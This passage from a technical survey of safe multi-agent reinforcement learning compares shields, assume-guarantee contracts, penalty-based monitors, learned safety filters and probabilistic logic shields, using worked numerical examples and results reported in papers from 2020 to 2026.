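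The designer can get around this limit by defining basic facts that carry more information. For example, "Holder k has not abandoned plate k before the goal" describes a history but counts as a single fact in the contract. Finding a suitable promise then depends largely on whether the designer has defined the right fact for the task. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) similarly observes that designing circular contracts is much harder than using given ones. Its method computes contracts and controllers together, but for linear systems rather than learning agents with temporal-logic rules.

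### Results in six small tasks

The experiments compare 15 algorithm variants, including learners with no shield, learners with limits on expected safety cost, ordinary shielded learners and two learners with contracts. Each variant was trained three times, for one million steps each time, on every task it could run on. The next table shows the results of the search for contracts, and its last column counts those whose promises are stricter than the global rule.

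| Task | Learning agents | Contracts considered | Certified | Stricter than the global rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | 2 | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland (trains on a single track) | 2 | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Warehouse | 2 | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

In every task except the warehouse, the number of contracts considered is one more than the limit the researchers set, which suggests that the search stopped at the limit before it ran out of candidates. It could have missed better contracts. In Pressure Plate, the limit was a single contract and only one passed, so the program had no others to choose from.

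The number of certified contracts also overstates how much choice there is in the other tasks. Only six of the 847 certified contracts are stricter than the global rule, and the other 841 must be equivalent to it. By the paper's definitions, equivalent contracts permit the same safe joint actions, so the fixed method of choosing rectangles gives the agents the same lists. The researchers call the foraging library small, although 390 contracts passed.

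In the warehouse, no certified contract adds anything to the global rule. The shield there is a central shield divided into rectangles, so the agents' success is evidence for joint certification but not for additional promises.

Adalat and colleagues report that contracts improve reward in the tasks where ordinary shields are available, and that the reward approaches that of Shielded-Joint-PPO. This is encouraging because Shielded-Joint-PPO controls all the agents centrally, but the evidence is limited because each curve averages only three runs. We also learn little from the comparison in Pressure Plate, where the ordinary shield prevents the runner from finishing the task. The warehouse and Connector have no ordinary decentralised shield for comparison.

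Selecting contracts added almost no training time. In the four tasks that allow both contracts and ordinary shields, runs of independent PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, took 0.73 to 1.04 hours with contracts and 0.77 to 1.06 hours with ordinary shields. These times exclude building the library, which is likely to be the bottleneck in larger tasks. To certify even one contract, the algorithm has to run the elimination on the joint states of all the agents and all their automata.

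In Car Platoon, Adalat and colleagues use three cars, with speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second and gaps below 20 metres. Brorholt and colleagues use ten cars, and their ordered promises avoid the joint model, which is already too large for three cars at the original speeds and gaps. A circular contract for the ten cars would require the joint model.

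## Monitors that penalise or check instead of blocking

Every shield described so far needs a model of the environment, because the elimination has to determine which states can follow which. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) notes that an agent can track the safety automaton's state by reading labels as it acts, without knowing the transition probabilities or the structure of the model. A monitor tracks the automaton this way, lets every action through, and penalises the agents when they break the rule. The designer may then need no model, and can also reward goals that the agents must eventually reach, which a safety shield cannot enforce. However, the agents can break the rule while they learn.

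### Adding the automaton to what the learners see

Standard learning algorithms require a reward that depends only on the latest state and action, as León and Belardinelli (2020) explain in *Extended Markov Games to Learn Multiple Tasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A penalty for breaking the alarm rule violates this requirement if the learners see only positions, because the penalty depends on whether an alarm sounded earlier.

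The solution, as with shields, is to let the learners see the automaton's state q as well as the environment's state s. They then play a product game with states (s, q) and the transition probabilities

P′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

where L(s′) is the label of the new state. With a penalty of c for a violation, agent i's reward is

R′ⁱ((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = Rⁱ(s, a, s′) − c if q′ is bad and q is not, and Rⁱ(s, a, s′) otherwise

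The agents act in the real environment while the automaton runs alongside it, so nobody has to write down the product game. But every agent must be able to observe the automaton's state q or work it out from the labels, much as agents with divided shields must keep track of the shield's state.

This penalty applies only when a violation happens, so entering a dead end is not penalised. The two robots with the trolley would lose points when it rolled through the doorway after an alarm. They would have to learn from repeated violations that speeding up at distance 4 was the mistake.

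### How a finite penalty can leave a risky policy optimal

Suppose an agent earns 100 for reaching its target and loses 1 per step. A narrow passage takes 4 steps, but the agent collides with a teammate there in 10 per cent of runs. A detour takes 10 steps and has a 1 per cent risk of collision. The agent can also avoid any risk of collision by staying where it is for all 50 steps of the episode. The table shows the expected total reward for three penalties.

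| Penalty c | Passage: 96 − 0.1c | Detour: 90 − 0.01c | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 93 | 89.7 | −50 |
| 100 | 86 | 89 | −50 |
| 20,000 | −1,904 | −110 | −50 |

With a penalty of c = 30, an agent that learns perfectly will choose the passage and keep colliding in one run out of ten. The detour becomes the best choice when c exceeds about 67, and staying put becomes the best choice when c exceeds 14,000. No penalty makes the agent reach its target without ever risking a collision.

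More generally, if a risky policy earns G more than a safe one before penalties and has a probability p of a violation, it remains better as long as the penalty c is less than G/p. The penalty therefore has to be larger when violations are rarer. If the passage had p = 0.0001 and the detour were completely safe, c would have to exceed 60,000.

### Raising the cost of a collision

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues varied the collision penalty in their four mazes to test how well penalties prevent collisions. With independent Q-learning, raising the penalty did not reliably eliminate collisions, and the agents took more steps to reach their targets. In the MIT and SUNY mazes, they learned to give up on the targets to avoid the high penalty. Independent learners had solved MIT without collisions at the 30-point penalty used in the main experiments, so raising the penalty can worsen a result that was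 already good.

An independent learner ignores the other agent, so it cannot distinguish an empty crossing from an occupied one, and the penalty lowers the crossing's value in both cases. This probably explains why a high penalty can lead an agent to avoid a route it needs.

CQ-learning, which takes detected conflicts into account, did better. Its collisions fell quickly with fairly little downside, but only the shields eliminated them. The agents kept an exploration rate of 5 per cent during evaluation, so some of the remaining collisions may have come from random moves, which a shield can stop but a penalty cannot.

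The timing of a penalty matters as well as its size. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2021) translated a written specification into penalties by hand, without an automaton, for up to eight agents in a simulated factory. One rule, similar to the alarm rule, requires agents to freeze while an emergency signal is active, although they could finish sooner by ignoring it. Six agents that faced all the penalties from the start learned to obey the signal but failed to finish their work within the 50-step limit. When they introduced the emergency penalty halfway through the 5,000 training episodes, the agents learned to do both. This schedule is only suitable for a simulator, because the agents had no reason to obey the signal for the first 2,500 episodes.

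Ritz and colleagues also object to relying only on blocking actions. If several agents need the same exit, blocking collisions can leave them stuck in front of it, because blocking gives them no incentive to take turns. Shielded agents therefore still need a reward that encourages coordination.

### Goals that a team must keep reaching

A monitor can also reward agents for progress. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) presents Almanac, an algorithm for teams that must satisfy several rules in full linear temporal logic. These can include liveness rules such as "keep returning to the charging station". Each rule has a Büchi automaton, which accepts any infinite run that passes through accepting states infinitely often.

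The agents receive a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. The discount factor is γ at those steps and 1 at all others, so a long wait between rewards does not reduce their value. A run that visits accepting states for ever is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

and a run that stops after f visits is worth (1 − γᶠ)/(1 − γ).

If γ is not close enough to 1, the agents may prefer a policy that never satisfies the rule. Suppose policy A satisfies the rule in half of all runs and earns nothing in the others, while policy B always makes 20 visits and then fails. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 5 and B is worth 8.8, so the agents would prefer B. With γ = 0.99, A is worth 50 and B only 18.2. Hammond and colleagues prove that a suitable γ exists, but how close to 1 it must be depends on probabilities that the agents don't know.

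Because Almanac does not discount between rewards, overestimated values can also persist on a loop of states without rewards, where each state's value is estimated from the next state's. Almanac therefore updates a state's value only when the agents next receive a reward or reach a state whose estimated value is zero.

With several rules φ₁, …, φₘ, the team maximises a weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying them:

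w₁ Pr(φ₁) + … + wₘ Pr(φₘ)

The weights work like a finite penalty. Suppose "never collide" and "eventually deliver" each have a weight of 0.5. A team that always delivers but collides in 10 per cent of runs scores 0.95. A team that never collides but delivers in only 80 per cent of runs scores 0.9, so the algorithm would rank the team that collides higher.

With unlimited training, Almanac converges to within an approximation error of an optimum of this sum. If each agent learns only its own policy, the optimum may be local, where no agent can improve the result alone. For example, two agents may both ignore a heavy piece of food because neither can load it alone. To guarantee a global optimum, each agent must learn the whole team's policy and use the same random seed. All agents then draw the same joint action, and each carries out its own part.

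These guarantees apply to cooperative teams whose members share their rewards. The proof also assumes that the agents can get from any state of the product game to any other under every policy. A safety automaton never leaves its bad state, so the game can meet this condition only if training restarts the run, as Almanac does at random. Even then, the condition means the agents will keep reaching the bad state during training.

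Hammond and colleagues compared Almanac with the exact optimum in random games with one to five agents and up to 512 states. After 5,000 episodes, the average error in the weighted sum was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, but it was 0.54 in one case. Errors this large would be unacceptable for most safety rules, and the theorem doesn't show how much more training would remove them.

### Agents with goals of their own

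Agents that belong to different owners may not share a reward. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) consider this case in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*. They also developed the contracts in the previous section, but here they use automata only for rewards. Each agent has its own temporal-logic goal and a required probability of achieving it.

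Every episode has a time limit, so "always" means until the episode ends and "eventually" means before it ends. A finite automaton can then check both kinds of goal. At the end of the episode, the agent receives 1 if it has achieved its goal and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, its expected reward is the probability of achieving the goal. The learners' state also includes the elapsed time, because the best action may depend on how much time is left.

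The agents aim for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium can still be unsafe. In Game 1, suppose an agent earns 10 if it alone chooses 1, earns nothing if it chooses 0, and loses c if both choose 1. In one equilibrium, each agent chooses 1 with probability 10/(10 + c). With c = 90, both choose 1 in 1% of runs, and no finite c makes this probability zero. The equilibria (1,0) and (0,1) are safe, but the agents may not settle on either.

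The Nash-Q algorithm estimates the value of each joint action and computes an equilibrium from these estimates at every state. Adalat and colleagues prove that it converges to an equilibrium under certain conditions. The proof requires that all agents observe the full product state and that small errors in the estimates do not cause a switch to an equilibrium with different payoffs. The agents must also try every joint action, including unsafe ones, infinitely often in every reachable state. In the experiments, Nash-Q finished only one of the eight tasks, a repeated matrix game, and exceeded the 96-hour limit in the other seven, so the results for those seven come from algorithms without this guarantee.

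An equilibrium does not ensure that an agent achieves its goal often enough. In one pursuit task, a guard had to catch an intruder with a probability of at least 0.3. If no agent can gain more than 0.05 by changing its policy, the guard catches the intruder with a probability of at most about 0.18, so more training cannot satisfy both conditions.

The researchers therefore test the finished policies on n new episodes. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probability of success differs from the observed share by at most

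√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 1,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, the margin of error is 0.043. The intruder in the pursuit task had an observed success rate of 1.000, but the test could certify only 0.957. Certifying 0.999 with this formula would take about 1.8 million episodes without a failure. In a harvesting task, an agent needed at least a 0.8 probability of both collecting an apple and avoiding being hit by a beam. Its observed rate was 0.817, but the test was inconclusive because the interval, from 0.774 to 0.860, included 0.8.

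### Checking a plan against an abstract model

If a model is available, a program can calculate such probabilities instead of estimating them from episodes. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) do this before training in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*. In their task, three robots collect flags in a building and try to reach the exit before a camera catches them. The full game has about 820 million states. The abstraction merges states that share the relevant labels and replaces single moves with longer manoeuvres, which produces a much smaller game.

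They express the requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic, which can put limits on the probability of an event. For example,

P<0.3 (eventually captured₂)

means that the probability of a camera ever catching robot 2 must be below 0.3. The researchers generated 1,000 joint plans for the abstract game and checked them with a program called Storm. Only one plan met all the requirements. Storm calculated a capture probability of 0.297 for robot 2 and 0.176 for robot 3, assuming the highest detection rate at each camera. The robots then learned detailed movements that followed this plan. In tests afterwards, cameras caught robot 2 in 11.8 per cent of runs and robot 3 in 5.2 per cent.

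This kind of check shows that a fixed plan keeps the probability of capture over a whole run below the limit, but it does not prevent capture in any particular run. The plan passes even though, in the model, cameras can catch robot 2 in almost 30 of every 100 runs. A worst-case shield would forbid every passage in view of a camera, because even the most careful way through has a detection probability of at least 5 per cent. The robots would probably collect fewer flags as a result.

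The calculated probabilities apply to the trained robots only if the abstract game matches the full one and the robots follow the plan. El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that a suitable match preserves requirements that do not mention the next step or a fixed number of steps. During training, a shield blocks any action that departs from the plan and penalises the robot 1 point. The researchers turn the shield off after training, so a robot that has learned the plan imperfectly can depart from it, and the check then no longer covers what the robot does. The researchers suspect this sometimes happened after a camera had caught a teammate, because the robots had seldom experienced that situation in training.

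The researchers also trained robots with a penalty but no shield, and ended an episode as soon as a robot departed from the plan. These forbidden departures ended 61 per cent of training episodes, though they do not always lead to capture. The trained robots still performed almost as well as those trained with the shield, with all three reaching the exit in 82.9 per cent of test runs, compared with 83.8 per cent.

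## Safety filters learned without a given model

A monitor works without a model but cannot stop a violation. A shield can prevent violations if it has a correct safety rule and a sound abstraction written in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues list both among the assumptions of their method. When nobody can write them, the agents have to learn what is dangerous, partly from accidents.

### How one missing transition voids the guarantee

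In the abstraction for the two robots and their trolley, the speed falls by 1 whenever both robots brake. Suppose the real floor is sometimes wet, so the wheels slip and the speed stays the same. The alarm sounds when the trolley is 4 cells from the doorway and moving at speed 2. The shield allows only braking, which in the abstraction takes the trolley to distance 2 at speed 1, where it can still stop in time. If the wheels slip once, the trolley reaches distance 2 at speed 2 and rolls into the room on the next step.

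Both robots followed the shield, and the elimination was correct. But the safety proof covers only transitions in the abstraction, so it doesn't apply to this run. The shield also has no safe action available at distance 2 and speed 2. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as a fixed emergency action or the safest one available, but in this state even braking is too late.

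Adding the slip to the abstraction restores the guarantee, but a worst-case shield must then assume that the wheels may slip every time. The elimination leaves only the 11 states that remained when neither robot could rely on the other to brake, so a trolley that stops two or more cells from the doorway can never move again. To build a less restrictive shield, the designer would need to know how often the wheels slip.

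Writing the model by hand can introduce errors, such as the bugs that Melcer and colleagues reported in 2022. Pranger and Könighofer avoid this step for a family of grid worlds, where one command generates the model from the environment's program and the user never has to read it. A generated model matches the simulator, so it also leaves out anything the simulator leaves out, such as a wet floor. The labels can be wrong too, for example when a camera fails to recognise an obstacle.

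A program can also learn the abstraction from the agent's experience and recompute the shield as the data grow. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) proves that such a shield is safe if the learned model is an abstraction of the system. The learning algorithm is guaranteed to learn such a model once the data include a particular set of sequences, but until then the shield may allow unsafe actions. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) uses a similar loop, in which the agent must experience some violations to learn what to avoid.

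### A safety score for each agent's actions

A safety filter for several agents must learn which joint actions are safe and let each agent choose its own part of the joint action separately. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025) train such a filter without a model or a written rule. After each joint action, the only safety information the learners receive is whether that action caused a violation in the current state. A rule with memory, such as the alarm rule, would therefore work only if the state recorded whether the alarm had sounded.

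For every agent i, a neural network learns a score Fⁱ(s, aⁱ) between 0 and 1 for each of the agent's actions. The agent may take any action that scores above 0.5. The filter combines these scores into a joint score:

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), min( F¹(s, a¹), …, Fⁿ(s, aⁿ) ) )

D is a free term, a separate network that can give any joint action any value. Training moves the joint score towards 1 for safe joint actions and towards 0.01 for unsafe ones, because a target of exactly 0 caused numerical problems. The next table shows one set of scores that fits Game 1, where the agents must not both choose 1.

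| Joint action | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score | Lower score | Free term D | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Agent 1 may choose either action and agent 2 may choose only 0, so the allowed joint actions form the rectangle {0,1} × {0}. The free term D is necessary because the safe set also contains (0,1). Without D, (0,1) could score 1 only if agent 2's action 1 scored 1. Agent 1's action 1 must also score 1 because (1,0) is safe, so the unsafe pair (1,1) would score 1 too.

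If the joint score is correct, every permitted combination is safe. The joint score is the maximum of several parts, one of which is the lower individual score. Since the joint score of (1,1) is 0.01, the lower individual score cannot exceed 0.01, and at least one agent blocks its part of the pair. The joint score does not have to be exact, because a score of 0.4 for an unsafe pair would still put one agent's score below the threshold of 0.5. The argument does not cover states where the network wrongly rates an unsafe pair above 0.5, which can happen in situations that the agents have rarely or never encountered.

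The filter must also leave each agent at least one allowed action. It turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers, divides each by the largest, and allows the actions whose scores are high enough. For example, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0 become scores of 0.1, 0.25 and 1, and the agent may take only the third action. With 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0, the scores are 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and the agent may take all three. The action with the largest number always scores 1, so at least one action is always allowed.

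The training objective has two extra terms. The first lowers D wherever the individual scores already mark a joint action as safe. Without it, D could learn the whole safe set by itself, and training would do little to give each agent more than one permitted action. The second pushes every individual score towards 0.01 or 1, because a training example may affect only the lowest score and let the others drift.

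The objective does not favour {0,1} × {0} over {0} × {0,1}, so which agent has the right of way may depend on chance. Agents from different training runs may therefore have incompatible lists.

The method needs far fewer comparisons than a search through joint actions. Six agents with five actions each have 15,625 joint actions, but they need to look up only 30 individual scores in total.

### Why a list that is never empty fails at a dead end

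At distance 1 and speed 1 after an alarm, the trolley enters the room whatever the robots do. All four joint actions are unsafe, so each should have a joint score of 0.01. But each robot has an action that scores 1, and the pair of those actions has a joint score of at least 1. The pair's squared error stays at 0.98 or more however long training lasts, and the filter permits it.

The filter also does not keep the trolley out of this dead end. If both robots push at distance 4 and speed 1, the trolley reaches the dead end at distance 3 and speed 2, but no violation occurs on that step. The training target for pushing is therefore 1, the value for a safe action, and the filter learns to allow it.

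Melcer and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every state has at least one joint action that causes no violation. This assumption usually holds for agents that can stop at once, but it often fails for agents with momentum. For cases where it fails, they suggest, but have not tested, counting an action as unsafe if it leads to a state with no safe action. A learner could then work backwards from the doorway to distance 3 and then to the push at distance 4, as the elimination does. It would need a separate estimate of which states have no safe action, and enough experience with alarms to make that estimate reliable.

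### Collisions in a maze and a kitchen

The experiments use the ISR maze, with random starting positions, and two kitchens from the cooking game *Overcooked*, where two agents cooperate to make onion soup. The agents share an area of two by three cells in the "Cramped Room" and a three-by-three area with a counter in the middle in the "Coordination Ring". The safety rule in every task forbids collisions between agents.

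The researchers used MAPPO to train three groups of agents: one with the learned filter, one without it, and one with a large extra penalty for collisions. They trained each group ten times, for up to two million steps. With the filter, collisions fell to an average of zero per episode in all three settings. These agents did collide earlier in training, because the filter could learn the rule only from collisions.

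In the maze, agents with the filter also earned more reward than both other groups. An episode ends when the agents either collide or reach their goals, and each step carries a small penalty. Untrained agents could therefore lose less reward by colliding straight away. If the penalty were 1 point for a step and 30 for a collision, for example, a quick collision would lose far fewer points than wandering for the full 500 steps. The filter soon prevented these early collisions, whereas the other agents kept ending episodes this way until they found the goals by chance.

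In the kitchens, a collision only wastes time. Agents without the filter were still colliding late in training, and the extra penalty stopped agents from learning a useful policy. Agents with the filter received almost as much reward as those without it. Melcer and colleagues suggest that the small gap may come from a slightly overcautious filter.

These results show that the filter can learn a simple rule in small tasks where an agent can always avoid an immediate collision. An average of zero collisions over ten trials does not rule out a rare collision later. The experiments also did not compare the filter with a shield computed from a model, although this would have been possible in ISR, where earlier shields prevented every collision from the first step of training.

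When the filter and the policies are trained together, the filter changes while the agents learn, so the usual convergence result for a single shielded agent no longer applies. That result treats the shield as a fixed part of the environment. In some runs, MAPPO had made one action about 10²⁰⁰ times more likely than the next most likely one before the filter blocked it. The sudden change produced enormous updates and numerical errors. Training now stops widening the gap once one action is about e²⁰, or 485 million, times more likely than another.

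The method requires an environment without dead ends and cooperative agents that all see the full state. Melcer and colleagues doubt that adding memory to the networks would be enough to justify using the method under partial observation, where individual and joint safety are related in a more complicated way. In Game 3, for instance, any score for agent 2 that ignores the hidden bit is wrong in at least one of the two states. Melcer describes safety without a given model as a best-effort goal.

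### Making risky actions less likely

Some designers cannot model how the environment moves but can say which actions are risky. Chatterji and Acar (2025), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use such knowledge to change the agents' policies. The designer writes a short program in ProbLog, a logic language with probabilities, which estimates the probability P(safe | s, a) that action a is safe in state s. The filter then replaces the policy π with

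π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

where P(safe | s) is the average safety of the actions that π would choose. Suppose an agent pushes with probability 0.8 and brakes with probability 0.2, and the program rates pushing as 10 per cent safe and braking as completely safe. The average safety is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. The new policy pushes with probability 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29, and its average safety is 0.74.

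This agent still pushes in more than a quarter of cases. Chatterji and Acar prove that each agent's new policy is at least as safe on average as its old one, but they do not guarantee that any particular step is safe. The filter blocks an action completely if the program gives it a safety of zero.

The proof also measures each agent's safety by that agent's own program, which may not match the safety of the team. In Game 2, the agents must choose different actions. If both programs rate 0 as safe and 1 as unsafe, agents that follow them perfectly will both choose 0 and break the joint rule every time. To guarantee the team's safety, the individual rules must together imply the joint one, as they must for the separately computed shields in the platoon.

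Even suitable programs leave some risk of an unsafe joint action. In Game 1, suppose each agent starts by choosing at random and each program rates action 1 as 50 per cent safe because it cannot predict the partner's action. The filter lowers each agent's probability of choosing action 1 from a half to a third, so the chance that both choose it falls from 25 to 11 per cent. Restricting the agents to the rectangle {0,1} × {0} would reduce that chance to zero.

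### Stag hunts and public goods

Chatterji and Acar use "safety" broadly, to include social norms such as cooperation. In their Stag Hunt game, two agents can hunt a stag together for a high reward or a hare alone for a low one. Unfiltered agents learned to hunt hares and earned about 2 points per round, while agents whose filter blocked hare hunting earned 5. The higher score came almost entirely from the filter, which left them only one action. In a second version, the filter steered agents towards hunting the stag 60 per cent of the time, and they hunted it in 58 per cent of rounds.

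A grid version tests the method better because the agents have to find the stag and arrive together. Catching it earns each agent 10 points, an agent that tries alone loses 2, and harvesting a plant earns 2. The weak filter encourages hunting only when both agents are next to the stag. The strong filter also sends them towards the stag and makes them wait for each other. The table shows averages per episode over five runs.

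| Filter | Plants harvested | Stags caught | Penalties for hunting alone | Reward in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 16 |
| Weak | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 80 |
| Strong | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 393 |

The strong filter led to far more cooperation, but both filters increased the number of failed solo hunts. Agents with a filter would have broken a rule against hunting alone about twice as often as agents without one. Average safety, by the programs' own definitions, was 0.95 or 0.96, which is high for a social norm but much too low for a rule against collisions.

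The Q-learning version of the method adds a penalty for low safety to the learning objective. In a preliminary test with one agent balancing a pole on a cart, the penalty made no significant difference to safety, which was already above 0.9 without it.

### When only some agents have a filter

In a public goods game with five agents, each can put its money into a common pot, which is then multiplied by a random factor and shared equally. If the factor averages 2.5, an agent that puts in 1 coin gets back only half a coin on average, but the group gains 1.5. Chatterji and Acar varied the number of agents, from none to all five, that had a filter making them always contribute. When the average factor was between 1 and 5, cooperation and average reward rose with the number of filtered agents.

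The effect was stronger when the agents shared the same neural networks. The filter changed how the shared networks learned, so agents without a filter also contributed more. They did this even at an average factor of 0.5, where a contribution loses money for the whole group, so shared training can spread harmful rules as well as good ones.

The five-agent stag hunt gave similar results. The agents caught more stags as more of them had filters, and with shared networks, filters on just two agents made a clear difference. The agents with fully shared networks also received the most penalties for failed hunts.

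This kind of influence is not enough for a strict safety rule, because the unfiltered agents can still take any action. The safe set determines whether filtering only some agents can work. In Game 1, a filter that restricts agent 2 to action 0 makes the pair safe even if agent 1 has no filter. In Game 2, a filter on one agent cannot stop the other from making the same choice.

### A guarantee despite uncertain probabilities

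A reweighted policy has no fixed limit on its total risk. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) sets such a limit for a single agent whose environment has unknown transition probabilities. The method still uses a safety automaton, but it estimates each transition probability from samples and keeps a range of plausible values. The shield must keep the probability of ever breaking the rule below a limit p, whichever values in those ranges are true.

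Suppose engineers test the trolley's brakes 1,000 times on the real floor and never see a slip. The method's 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of a slip then runs from 0 to 0.37 per cent. More tests would lower the upper end but never bring it to zero, so samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible.

The researchers avoid this problem by assuming either that they know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has a minimum probability. If that minimum is 1 per cent, 368 tests without a slip are enough to rule out slipping at the same confidence level. A complete model needs more tests, because the designer has to be confident about all the transitions at once.

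The shield then treats p as a limit on the total risk of the whole run. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and a passage carries a crash risk of between 1 and 3 per cent. The shield assumes 3 per cent. After the agent survives one trip through the passage, the risk of everything that follows can be at most (0.05 − 0.03)/0.97, or about 2.1 per cent. The agent can then choose the passage again with a probability of at most 0.69, even if its other option is completely safe. A shield that applied the 5 per cent limit to each action separately would allow the passage every time.

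Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows respects the limit. In three small tasks, each with two variants, they took between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. Their shields met the required safety level in tests, while shields that used a single best estimate often missed it when samples were scarce. The tests covered only 15 episodes for each of three runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measured rates. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

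All the samples came from a simulator, where accidents do no harm. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead collect samples while the agent learns its task. They assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. If an action's risk might be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent and the limit is 20, a cautious shield blocks it, so the agent never gathers the data that might show it to be acceptable.

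Their solution is to let the agent ignore the shield in 5 per cent of steps and pick a random action. In a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy had about a 4 per cent chance of an unsafe episode, compared with 99 per cent without a shield. The policy earned less than half the reward of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. In an aircraft task, the chance of an unsafe episode was still 8.3 per cent, although the shield's threshold was 5 per cent. This shield does not keep a risk budget for the whole run, and when no action meets the threshold, it allows the least dangerous ones.

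### What several agents would need

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues plan to extend their method to games with several players. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) provides part of the groundwork by calculating worst-case results for agents that act at the same time under uncertain transition probabilities. Its algorithms check such games but do not give each agent a shield.

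Sampling would take many more tests, because the next state depends on the joint action. For six agents with 15,625 joint actions, ruling out rare transitions at 368 tests per joint action would take 5.75 million tests for each state. An abstraction that treats distant agents separately could reduce this number, but the designer would have to know that these agents don't affect each other.

The agents would also have to share the risk budget. Suppose two robots have a joint limit of 5 per cent, and each can take a shortcut that adds a 3 per cent risk of an accident. Either robot may take its shortcut alone, but if both do, the total risk is close to 6 per cent. As in Game 1, the designer has to decide in advance which robot may use the budget. Splitting it equally would give each robot 2.5 per cent, so neither could be sure of taking its shortcut.

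After each step, every agent would need to work out how much of the risk budget remains. That depends on what the other agents did and on how the shield divided the remaining risk among the possible next states. Without communication, the agents could agree on the amount only if each could deduce it from what it observes.
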